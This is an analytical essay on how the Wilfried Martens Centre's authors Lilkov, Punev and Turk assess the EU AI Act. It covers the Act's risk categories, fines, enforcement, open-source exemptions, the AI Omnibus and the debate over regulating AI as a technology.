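# The Wilfried Martens Centre on the EU AI Act

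## The Martens Centre, its publications on AI and the law they discuss

The Wilfried Martens Centre for European Studies is a think tank in Brussels and the official political foundation of the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right party in the European Union. Since 2021 the Centre has published a few texts on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Three authors wrote most of these texts, and they disagree. Dimitar Lilkov supports a binding law but doubts that member states will enforce it well. Anastas Punev would keep the Act but make it less burdensome for business. Žiga Turk thinks the EU should not regulate AI as a technology at all.

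### The Centre, the party and the Group

The EPP founded the Centre in 2007 and later named it after Wilfried Martens, a Belgian prime minister who led the party from 1990 until 2013. European political foundations such as the Centre do research and organise debate for their parties, and the European Parliament pays for most of that work. According to the imprint of the Centre's *7Ds In Depth* (2024), a book of policy proposals, the Parliament helped to fund the book, but sole responsibility for the opinions in it lies with the author, not with the Parliament or the Centre.

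Two other bodies carry the EPP name. The party is a federation of national parties, such as Germany's Christian Democrats and Spain's People's Party. The EPP Group consists of the members who sit for the EPP in the European Parliament. Only the Group, not the party or the Centre, could table amendments to the AI Act and vote on them. People move between the three bodies. Klaus Welle, who chairs the Centre's Academic Council, was secretary general of the party, then of the Group, and then for more than a decade of the Parliament's administration. The Centre's president, Mikuláš Dzurinda, is a former prime minister of Slovakia. The Centre is therefore close to the party's leadership, but its papers do not bind the party or the Group.

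### The texts on the Act

On 29 April 2021, eight days after the Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act, the Centre streamed a discussion of AI governance with Lilkov, then its research officer for the digital economy, energy and the environment. *Regulating artificial intelligence in the EU* (Lilkov 2021), the Centre's first substantial text on the subject, appeared late that year in its policy journal, *European View*. The article examined the Commission's draft and assessed how well the authorities could enforce it. Lilkov returned to the subject in a video streamed on 30 March 2022, *What is the Future of the European AI Act?*, and wrote an article on the digital single market in 2023.

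In April 2023 the Martens Centre released the first version of a policy programme for the EU's 2024–9 term, which it revised after consulting stakeholders. The Centre's *The 7Ds for Sustainability* (2023) contains 175 proposals in seven fields: debt, decarbonisation, defence, democracy, demography, de-risking globalisation and digitalisation.

Turk published *Brussels is About to Protect Citizens from Intelligence* (2024) on the Centre's blog on 13 February 2024, before the final votes on the Act. Turk is a professor at the University of Ljubljana with degrees in engineering and computer science, has held two ministerial posts in Slovenia, and sits on the Centre's Academic Council. *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Turk, 2024), published in *European View* in April, is a longer and calmer version of the argument. It proposes rules that would apply to a behaviour regardless of the tool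 a person uses.

In April 2024 the Centre also published seven papers that expanded the 7Ds programme. One of them includes a two-page chapter on AI by Punev, a practising lawyer who teaches at Sofia University's law faculty, with one page of argument and a table of nine proposals. Lilkov and Turk wrote chapters on other digital subjects in the same paper. Lilkov writes about Europe's influence abroad and lists the AI Act among the European laws that should serve as global templates. Turk writes about research and industry and does not discuss the Act, but does call for a review to reduce the regulatory burden on digital companies. The Centre combined the seven papers into one book in June. On 30 December 2024 it published an extended digitalisation volume of *The 7Ds* (2024), in which Punev's chapter is titled "Implementing the EU AI Act: How Soon Is Now?".

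No policy brief or research paper devoted to the Act was found. The Martens Centre's online list of digital publications includes policy briefs on election disinformation (June 2024) and the digital euro (January 2025), and a research paper on how small firms adopt digital technology (September 2026). The list is incomplete, since it omits the articles by Lilkov and Turk in *European View*, so a paper on the Act may still exist. In 2026 the Centre returned to related subjects in three items whose titles don't name the AI Act: a podcast on simplifying digital rules, a blog post on subsidiarity and AI, and an interview about EU deregulation with Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad.

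### Which texts speak for the Centre

The 2023 programme comes closest. The Centre issued it under its own name and drew on its staff's expertise. Dzurinda calls the programme the Centre's "strategic document" in his foreword to *The 7Ds Extended*, also a Centre publication.

The 2024 chapters represent the Centre's views less directly, because it invited outside experts to offer what the preface calls "their own, more extensive proposals" based on the 2023 text. Centre staff, including Lilkov, edited the chapters. They gave the AI chapter to Punev, who takes the Act as given and asks how to apply it, although Turk was also writing for the volume. This choice may suggest that the editors wanted advice on implementation more than a case against the law. But it is weak evidence of a Centre position, because the Centre's own journal published Turk's case against the law in the same month.

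The journal articles and the blog post express their authors' own views. This is true even of Lilkov, who works for the Centre, whereas Turk only advises it.

### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The AI Act is a horizontal law, with one set of rules for health, policing, recruitment and every other sector. On the day it entered into force, the law firm Slaughter and May described it in *EU AI Act in force today* as technology specific and cross-sectoral, the two features Turk objects to most. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the Union harmonise national rules for the single market. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the Act a hybrid. Most of its provisions are modelled on product safety law, and a smaller number, chiefly the bans, protect fundamental rights.

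The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The 2021 draft instead listed techniques, including machine learning and statistical methods. The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, points out in *The EU AI Act* that even a lift might qualify under a strict reading of the final wording. In practice, much depends on the system's intended purpose, which determines which of four risk levels it falls into.

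The Act bans uses in its highest risk category, unacceptable risk. These include manipulation that causes serious harm, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment), and live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing person. The number of bans rose from four in the draft to eight in the adopted Act. Parliament and Council added, for instance, a ban on predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, and they extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies.

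Most of the Act is about high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a machine. It can also be high-risk if it serves a purpose in one of eight listed fields, which include education, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. The final text, unlike the draft, exempts a system in a listed field from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

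The next level down is limited risk, where providers mainly have to be transparent. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, counts as minimal risk and carries no specific duties under the risk levels.

### What a high-risk provider must do

Most of the obligations fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before selling the system, the provider must set up a process for managing risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and build the system so that it logs its operation and a person can oversee it. The system must also reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, which Punev singles out as excessive for open-source developers.

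The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. Providers do this themselves for most systems in the eight listed fields, but an independent "notified body" may have to do it for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. Providers must also enter most high-risk systems from the listed fields in an EU database. The Act gives lighter duties to "deployers", the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

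Several of these requirements are loosely worded. CFG gives the example of human oversight, which must be "effective", although the Act does not specify what a provider has to do to achieve this. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into technical specifications, and in 2024 that work was already going slowly.

### General-purpose models and the open-source exemptions

The largest difference between the draft and the adopted Act concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The 2021 proposal had no rules for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission finished its draft. The draft's four risk levels did not fit ChatGPT well because, as Gstrein and colleagues explain, the scheme assigns risk by purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Parliament's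 version of June 2023 defined "foundation models" and general-purpose systems separately. The final text dropped the term "foundation models", though Punev and others continued to use it.

The legislators responded by regulating the model itself, separately from the systems that companies build on it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it made and tested the model, give developers who build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

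Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This threshold is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. CFG considers these rules too weak for future models because they rely first on what companies report about themselves.

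The Act has two open-source exemptions, one for AI systems and one for general-purpose models. The Act does not apply to an AI system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules for systems such as chatbots. The provider of an open-source general-purpose model need not write the technical documentation or the information for developers, provided that anyone may use, change and share the model and that its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. The provider must still produce a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, and according to the Act's recitals, neither does a model that its provider monetises.

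A company that builds a high-risk product on an open model must therefore meet the high-risk rules for that product. The developer who published the model does not become a high-risk provider merely because someone else built such a product on it.

### Fines and enforcement

The Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower figure applies.

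| Breach | 2021 draft | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Data requirements for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Wrong or misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Rules on general-purpose models | No such rules | €15 million or 3% |

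The maximum fine for banned practices was the only one to rise between the draft AI Act and the adopted version. The maximum fell by half for providers of high-risk systems that mishandle data.

Enforcement is split between national authorities and the Commission. Market surveillance authorities designated by each member state supervise high-risk systems and enforce the bans. The draft already had this arrangement, with a European AI Board of national representatives to coordinate the authorities, and it is the part that worried Lilkov in 2021. Under the adopted Act, the Commission oversees general-purpose models through a new AI Office. The Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, and the Commission can fine the provider or have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

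The rules apply in stages. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most of the other rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Parliament and Council reached political agreement on this amendment in May 2026. Even Punev's second chapter appeared five weeks before the bans took effect, so all three authors had no enforcement record on which to base their predictions of how the Act would work.

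## The case for keeping the law and making it workable

Lilkov and Punev both ask how a binding EU law on AI can work in practice. Lilkov's 2021 article assesses the Commission's draft, and Punev's first chapter assesses the version that Parliament and the Council agreed in December 2023.

### Why Lilkov prefers a law to pledges

Before the draft, governments and companies dealt with AI mostly through statements of principle. The OECD and the G20 issued principles for trustworthy AI, large technology companies published their own, and an expert group set up by the Commission wrote ethics guidelines in 2019. Critics alleged that industry had too much influence over the group and called the result "ethics-washing". Lilkov notes that Chinese companies and government-affiliated think tanks have made similar promises, which he doubts can hold given China's human rights record. Anyone can easily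 make such promises, so they reveal little about how a company or a government will behave. Lilkov therefore agrees with the Commission that neither ethical standards nor self-regulation will suffice.

Lilkov's case for acting at EU level is partly about cost. Without an EU law, member states might each write their own, and a company selling across the EU could face 27 sets of requirements. One demanding law may be cheaper to follow. This argument assumes that national governments would legislate if the EU did not, an assumption he doesn't examine. It also assumes that national authorities would apply the EU law in much the same way, which he seriously doubts.

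He doesn't expect the draft to guarantee Europe's leadership in AI or to stifle innovation, and he stresses that the Commission wants to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. He calls the attempt "risky but much needed" because it would show other countries that competition in AI must not become a race to the bottom. He writes that the final law should be binding but flexible, though he doesn't specify which provisions should be flexible.

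### Gaps in the bans

Lilkov welcomes the ban on manipulative AI but questions whether anyone could enforce it. The draft prohibited systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Lilkov sees no objective threshold for psychological harm, and causation would also be hard to prove. If a recommendation algorithm led a viewer towards extremist videos over many months, an authority would have to separate its influence from that of the viewer's friends, interests and other reading.

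The adopted Act addresses part of this objection. It covers deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and it applies if a system has the effect of distorting behaviour, so an authority does not have to prove intent. But the Act now requires "significant harm", and someone still has to decide what counts as significant and link the harm to the system.

Lilkov points to two gaps in the draft's rules on facial recognition. The ban covered only live identification, so police could still run the same software on recorded footage, which the EU's data protection authorities warned could discourage people from exercising their rights. It also covered only law enforcement, leaving out uses such as crowd control or public health. The adopted Act partly closes the first gap. It classes identifying people in recordings as high-risk and generally requires police to get authorisation from a court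 or an independent administrative authority to search for a suspect this way. The ban still applies only to live use for law enforcement, so other uses fall mainly under the high-risk rules and data protection law.

### What compliance might cost

Lilkov takes his cost estimates for the high-risk requirements from a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues produced at the Commission's request. He reports that bringing one AI product into line with the draft Act would cost close to €10,000, and that buying extra services or hiring staff could raise this to €30,000. He calls the figures approximate. They are still forecasts five years later because the EU postponed the high-risk rules before they applied, and providers have not yet had to carry out the full procedure under the Act.

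Newer evidence concerns the sources of cost more than the amount. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) records general support for sorting AI by risk, but also complaints about high compliance costs, redundant documentation and the work of determining a system's category. These complaints suggest that the cost depends heavily on how clear the rules are, since a company that cannot tell whether its product is high-risk must pay for advice before it can begin to comply. They don't establish that €10,000 was too low.

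Some small companies have supported regulating AI. DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) reported on a trial in which start-ups and other small firms tested the draft law. The participants were positive about the need for regulation and appreciated clear rules. This finding carries some weight because DIGITALEUROPE is an industry association that lobbies for technology companies. Two years later, clarity was still missing. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* argued for postponement because technical standards, official guidance and other aids to compliance were incomplete. The alliance, which represents small digital firms, supported the Act's goals but complained that large companies could manage without these aids and small ones could not.

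### Enforcement and the precedent of the GDPR

Lilkov worries mainly about enforcement and cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and several have lacked the staff or money to do so. Lilkov expected the same shortages under the AI Act, and he expected some countries to supervise companies more strictly than others. In 2023 he added that some data protection authorities handle a disproportionate number of cases.

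The comparison only partly fits the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment usually leads cross-border cases, so Ireland's regulator became responsible for many of the largest American firms. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for high-risk systems, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so one overloaded national regulator is less likely to hold up the most important cases. Uneven supervision is a greater danger, because authorities in 27 countries can interpret the high-risk rules differently.

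Early evidence supports Lilkov on this point. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing or had not put their choice into law. Existing plans tended to concentrate approval of certifying bodies in one authority but divide market surveillance among many. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, had warned in December 2024 that such a "bewildering combination of authorities" could repeat the GDPR's inconsistencies. These findings concern preparation and cannot show how well the authorities will perform once the high-risk rules apply.

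Lilkov also noted that the EU was creating one board after another. The AI Board would work beside the European Data Protection Board and a new board for digital services, all consisting of national representatives supported by the Commission. A recommendation algorithm on a social network could concern all three. He called these structures "quasi-federalist" and left open whether they would work together. The adopted Act added a scientific panel and an advisory forum. It also gave the chair of the AI Board to a member state, whereas the draft had given it to the Commission. In September 2026 a contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) wrote that, even after the AI Omnibus, it was unclear how the national authorities, the AI Office and the AI Board would work together in practice.

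Moving work to Brussels does not remove the shortage of staff. Lilkov saw some merit in a stronger role for the Commission, including its power to challenge the competence of the bodies that certify high-risk systems, but by 2023 he was warning that the new digital laws would strain the Commission too. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the EPP Group, put the AI Office's staff at about 85, of whom only around 30 worked on implementing the Act. He wanted more than 200 people on that task in 2025. In *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello examine how member states carry out four EU digital laws, including the AI Act. They argue that the line between central and national enforcement is much less sharp in practice than legal scholars usually assume. If so, the Commission can't make up for weak national authorities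 simply by taking over some of their cases.

Regulatory sandboxes raise the same problem of capacity. A sandbox lets a company develop and test a system under an authority's supervision and guidance before selling it. The draft provided for sandboxes but did not oblige member states to create them, and Lilkov feared that small firms would depend on how active their national administration was. He also wondered whether firms would spend more time taking part than they saved. The adopted Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others, which resolves the first concern in law. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies three remaining difficulties: the authorities' capacity, coordination between them, and whether providers will find sandboxes attractive enough to join. Financial regulators have run sandboxes for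 years, but an AI sandbox must handle a far wider range of risks than one for payment apps.

### Rules, market power and the next term

The Commission hoped from the start that other countries would follow its rules. Lilkov reported this aim in 2021 without much comment, but was more sceptical in *Technological sovereignty?* (2023), an article for the Centre's 7Ds project. Dzurinda (2023) lists Lilkov as one of the original programme's eight authors. Lilkov argues that the Brussels effect lasts only as long as the European market has enough economic weight, because foreign companies adopt EU rules in order to sell in the EU.

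His figures show that Europe's technology industry is weak. Only two of the world's 20 largest technology companies in 2022 were European, and the EU had none of the dozen most valuable unicorns (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars). More than 60% of European companies reported difficulty filling technical jobs. But the Brussels effect depends mainly on how much Europe buys, which these figures don't measure. An American company may adapt its products for more than 400 million Europeans even if it has no European competitor. The figures better support the point that a region with few leading companies has less technical expertise to draw on when it writes rules and fewer firms to promote its standards abroad.

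Lilkov blames the weakness on a lack of scale rather than on regulation, and treats the claim that too many rules will kill Europe's digital industry as a narrow assumption. National borders still divide the single market, so companies struggle to grow beyond their home country. He also opposes using the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating technology policy, to water down European rules. In his chapter in the Martens Centre's *7Ds In Depth* (2024), he repeats that being first to write the rules does not bring leadership by itself, although he still wants the AI Act to serve as a model abroad.

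For the 2024–9 term, Lilkov recommends "deepening rather than widening". He says the EU should enforce the laws it has, including the AI Act, and cut red tape for small and innovative companies. He does not name any provision of the AI Act that should be removed, and he wants easier access to capital as much as simpler rules. The Commission later took a similar course. According to *The Transition to a New Digital Policy Agenda*, by the Irish think tank IIEA, observers expected the Commission that took office at the end of 2024 to concentrate on implementation, and it then set out to simplify the rules as well. The two aims can conflict, because companies and authorities find it harder to prepare for a law while legislators are changing it.

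### Punev's proposals for enforcement

Punev's chapter begins with the same precedent, the GDPR, which he describes as a law that the EU celebrated as a global first and then enforced poorly. He expects similar inconsistency under the AI Act. He adds that millions of small and medium-sized enterprises have "reportedly" failed to comply with the GDPR's excessive burdens, but cites no source for the number. Lilkov concludes from the GDPR that authorities need more resources, while Punev draws the further lesson that a law can overburden small companies.

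Punev's nine proposals form three programmes, the first on enforcement. Before the Act enters into force, he would assess whether small firms can comply with it. He would also limit "political intrusion" by EU authorities in approving the organisations that certify high-risk systems. He asks for an analysis of how the Act and the GDPR fit together, and for a review of the EU-level authority's powers in light of its budget and the division of work with member states.

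Punev and Lilkov disagree about certification. Lilkov sees the Commission's power to challenge certifying bodies as a useful check on weak national supervision, while Punev worries that EU authorities will interfere. The adopted Act combines the two approaches by having national authorities approve the bodies and letting the Commission investigate any whose competence it doubts.

The European Parliament's *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* has since provided the requested legal analysis, covering the GDPR and several other digital laws. The AI Act and the GDPR do overlap. For example, a public body that uses a high-risk system to decide on benefits may have to assess the system's effects on data protection under the GDPR and on fundamental rights under the AI Act. The AI Act lets the body build on the first assessment when it prepares the second, but the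 body must still comply with both laws.

### Liability, users and open-source models

The second programme aims to make the law more predictable and less burdensome. Punev argues that the Act defines levels of risk but is vague about who is responsible along the supply chain. He proposes legislation to divide liability among the companies behind an AI system, with risk criteria that the EU can update as technology develops. He would also adapt the GDPR's case law on responsibility to AI providers.

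This is only partly fair to the adopted text, which does say who must meet the high-risk requirements. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. But the Act does not settle who pays compensation when such a system injures someone. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but Euronews reported in February 2025 that the Commission had dropped it from its work programme because negotiations had made no progress. A revised product liability law covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It helps people harmed by defective products but leaves other AI-related claims largely to national law, so Punev's point about liability still stands. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*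 also lists unclear responsibilities and the transfer of liability in the supply chain among the current problems.

Punev also objects that a law modelled on product safety does not expressly guarantee users' rights. He wants inviolable individual rights and better complaint procedures, for instance ones that group similar complaints. His example, a property right in one's genetic data, has little to do with most AI systems. The adopted Act gives people more rights than his account implies. Anyone who believes that someone has broken it can complain to a market surveillance authority. For most types of high-risk system in the listed fields, a person can also ask for an explanation when a decision based on the system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A job applicant rejected on the basis of ranking software could use this right, but the Act does not entitle them to compensation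 or a new decision.

Finally, Punev proposes considering whether to exempt open-source models from some duties and checking whether the Act's fines could be stifling. He argues that an open-source foundation model could become high-risk because of a single one of its possible uses, and that its developers would then face excessive burdens, such as keeping documentation for ten years. This misdescribes the adopted Act, which places those duties on whoever builds the high-risk product. If a company uses an open model to build software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first, that company, not the model's developer, must keep the documentation for ten years.

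The Act contains another ten-year duty for general-purpose models, but it falls on the representative that non-EU providers must appoint. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. So the EU had largely granted what Punev asked for by the time his chapter appeared.

His concern still applies in a narrower form, because the company making the hospital software must document its own system and may have to investigate the model if the exempt developer has published little about it. This could be expensive for small companies that choose open models because they are free. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, the full study behind the policy brief, discusses a voluntary reference repository for general-purpose models.

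### Exporting the Act or dividing it by sector

Punev's third programme concerns Europe's role in the world. He recommends that the EU work more closely with the United States on common standards and on the dangers of advanced AI and biotechnology, and play a larger part in the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced guiding principles for AI developers. He also says the EU should promote the Act by emphasising its advantages instead of its heavy fines, and should try to "export" some of its main provisions. The last of the nine proposals is to adopt "a more vertical approach", with rules for particular applications, as China does.

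The last two proposals are hard to combine. A single law for all sectors is relatively easy to present as a model because other countries can copy its definitions and risk levels. If the EU moves the substance into separate rules for medicine, machinery and finance, it has less of a common model to offer. Punev sees China's sector-by-sector rules as competition for the Act because they may adapt faster, but he doesn't explain how the EU could match that speed and still promote one comprehensive law. The EU could export the general principles and leave the detailed requirements to each sector, but he does not develop this idea.

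The adopted Act already does this in part. It leaves the high-risk requirements for products such as cars and aircraft to those products' own laws. After the Commission proposed similar treatment for medical devices, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for extending it to other comparable products. Manufacturers who already follow detailed safety rules would then have one procedure instead of two. But each sector could end up with a different standard for the same kind of AI. Industries would then face the kind of differences in rules that Lilkov wanted a common law to prevent between countries.

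## The case against regulating AI as a technology

Lilkov and Punev differ over how to make the AI Act work, but Žiga Turk opposes regulating AI as a technology. He would regulate activities such as healthcare, education and policing, with rules that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. He argues that people can use any technology well or badly, from a stone knife to nuclear energy, so the law should regulate how people use technology rather than the technology itself.

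### Patterns, science and expression

Turk says that current AI finds patterns in data, such as a link between a laboratory result and a disease, and generates new material that follows learned patterns, such as an essay or a building design. He thinks the law should not prohibit finding patterns, because it is the basis of rational thought and science. Generating material is a way of creating things, which freedom of expression protects even when software helps. Because patterns exist in every field, Turk concludes that a law on AI as such would regulate "what humans are allowed to discover and what they are allowed to create".

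This argument is strongest for research and for tools that help people write or draw, but the Act regulates both lightly. It exempts AI developed solely for scientific research and imposes only transparency duties on most writing tools. Turk says on the Martens Centre's blog that exempting scientists or giving them more money is not a solution, because research is less ambitious without users and a free market to drive it.

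The argument is weaker for most high-risk systems, because the people who use them also act on the patterns they find. An employer may learn that applicants from one district tend to leave sooner, but the harm comes when it rejects them for that reason. Turk's own examples include a rule against predictive policing that applies whether the police find the patterns with AI, with Excel or through an old officer's experience. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody should prohibit finding patterns, unless he means that the state needs tighter limits than private citizens do.

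He also objects to requiring AI systems to be explainable. Some are too mathematically complex for anyone to understand why they gave one answer rather than another, so a strict duty to explain could rule out useful tools. Supporters of the Act conclude from the same complexity that such systems need extra checks before anyone uses them to make decisions about people.

### The printing press and the early internet

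Turk compares AI with two earlier technologies that had uses in every field. Authorities at first controlled printing through censorship and licences. The Catholic Church published an index of forbidden books in 1559, and an English law of 1662 required printers to obtain a licence. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man (1789) and the American First Amendment (1791) instead limited the state's power to interfere. Turk notes that no democracy sorted the uses of the printing press into levels of risk.

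He concludes from this history that governments should be able to do only what the law lists, while citizens should be free to do anything it doesn't prohibit. He thinks courts can settle new disputes as they arise. He accuses EU politicians of worrying about what private individuals could do to weaken governments when they should worry about governments using AI for mass surveillance.

His second comparison is with the internet of the 1990s, which American lawmakers left largely alone. One of their few targeted rules was Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He credits this approach with creating the platform industry in AI lab's *Žiga Turk*, a podcast interview. But Section 230 is a rule for one technology, since it protects websites but not newspapers. It supports his case for light regulation more than his case for technology-neutral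 regulation.

The comparison with printing also fits some AI systems better than others. A printer's licence controlled what people could publish. Software that runs an insulin pump is more like other medical equipment, which manufacturers must show to be safe before selling it.

The Act is closer to Turk's rule about governments and citizens than he suggests. Several of its bans apply to the state, including the bans on live facial recognition by police, predicting crime from profiling alone, and social scoring.

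Turk also writes that the Act expects all AI "services" to be registered. The duty is much narrower. The text in the European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register high-risk systems in the listed fields, and systems in those fields that they have judged not to be high-risk. An ordinary chatbot or spam filter needs no entry. Public authorities must register their own use of most of these high-risk systems, while private companies need not, so here the Act is stricter with governments. However, entries for law enforcement, migration and border control, the uses that Turk fears most, go into a section that the public cannot see.

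### One hiring tool under three kinds of law

Turk describes two alternatives to the Act. A technology-specific approach would add AI provisions to the law of each field. A technology-independent approach, which he prefers, would prohibit a behaviour whatever tool a person uses. He cites Switzerland's plan to adapt its existing laws, such as those on data protection, equal treatment and product liability, instead of writing a separate AI law.

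His article mentions software that screens job applications, which is a useful test case. Suppose a company sells a program that is trained on past hiring decisions and ranks new applicants by their CVs.

Under the AI Act, this program is high-risk. Its provider must check the training data, document and test the program, put it through a conformity assessment and register it. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the program and assign a competent person to oversee it. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk rules for AI in employment will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

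The recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act therefore does not apply to a spreadsheet formula that a manager writes to reject everyone with a two-year gap in employment, but it does apply to a trained program that learns to mark down the same people. The applicants lose the job for the same reason in both cases, and Turk objects to this kind of inconsistency.

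Under the technology-specific option, employment law would contain a clause on AI screening. Turk leaves open whether the clause would forbid it. Labour inspectors and employment courts know more about hiring than a general AI authority does, and lawmakers would not have to find one set of requirements that suits both recruitment and medicine. Punev's "more vertical approach" has similar advantages. But the clause would still need a definition of AI and would still treat the spreadsheet and the trained program differently.

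The technology-independent option removes that difference. The law would forbid employers to reject people on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin, whether a manager, a spreadsheet or a trained program made the selection. EU equality law already does this. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Rejecting applicants with gaps in employment could qualify if it mainly excluded mothers. The AI Act leaves these laws in force and adds further duties, so Turk's case depends on whether the older laws are enough by themselves.

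### What older laws miss

Equality law relies heavily on people who suspect discrimination and have evidence to support the suspicion. A rejected applicant must establish facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to disprove it. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice turned down for a job. It held that EU law did not entitle her to learn whether the company had hired someone else or on what criteria, although a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination. Software that ranks applicants makes discrimination harder to show, because even the employer may not know why the program ranked someone low.

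A flawed hiring program can also do more harm than a prejudiced manager at one company, because it can turn down the same person at every company that buys it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the published text of the AI Omnibus, names bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency among the risks specific to AI that the high-risk rules address. Tests and records made before the program is sold give an authority evidence that no single applicant could collect.

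This is the strongest reply to Turk. He could answer that the law should require every employer to record and justify its selection methods, whether or not it uses software. He does not propose this, and it would burden small firms that hire after a single interview. But the reply does not justify the whole Act, because the definition of AI also covers systems that reason from human-encoded knowledge, and people can often follow the steps these systems take.

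Fake images show the same difficulty. Turk says that if deepfakes need labels, they need them whether someone made them with AI, Photoshop or a sharp blade. The AI Omnibus instead added a ban aimed at AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

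A 2024 directive already requires member states to make publishing such images a crime, whatever tool was used. The new ban also applies to providers, which may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them because it lacks reasonable safeguards. A rule against the user's behaviour would normally apply only after someone had made or shared an image. The legislators accepted that the ban restricts freedom of expression but considered the restriction justified, partly because it covers only realistic images and does not apply where the person has consented.

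### How neutral a law on AI can be

Technology neutrality has been a principle of EU lawmaking for decades. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) distinguish three meanings of the term: the law should treat technologies that do the same job alike, remain applicable as technology changes, and avoid steering innovation towards a particular solution. Turk relies on all three. His Photoshop comparison is about equal treatment, and his prediction that politicians who regulate each new technology "will always be behind the curve" is about laws that go out of date. On innovation, he expects the Act to limit what European developers attempt.

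Their paper, whose supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, gives the Act more credit than Turk does. The Act's definition of an AI system describes what the system does and leaves open how developers build it. The clearest departure from neutrality is the computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers can now get strong results from smaller models, so the amount of computing used in training may become a poor guide to danger. Meyers and colleagues still accept that lawmakers may single out a technology if they have an objective reason, for example that it is a reasonable indicator of risk.

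Other work partly supports Turk. *LLMs meet the AI Act* warns that legislators may have to revise the law too often as technology changes. They already had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, before they had even adopted the Act. The AI Omnibus is weaker evidence for this concern, since the EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because standards and national preparations were late, not because the technology had changed. *Next steps for the EU's AI Act*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, recommends keeping regulation as technology-neutral as possible because AI has proved so hard to define. But HIIT also wants fast and affordable certification of AI products, so it accepts checks before sale that go beyond a ban on harmful behaviour.

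### National powers

Turk objects on grounds of subsidiarity that the Act applies to AI in internal security, justice, education, healthcare and culture, which he describes as national responsibilities. He sees the Act as another way for Brussels to extend its powers beyond the treaties. He is partly right about the treaties. In education, culture and most of healthcare, the EU can mainly support what member states do, but in justice and internal security it shares responsibility with them.

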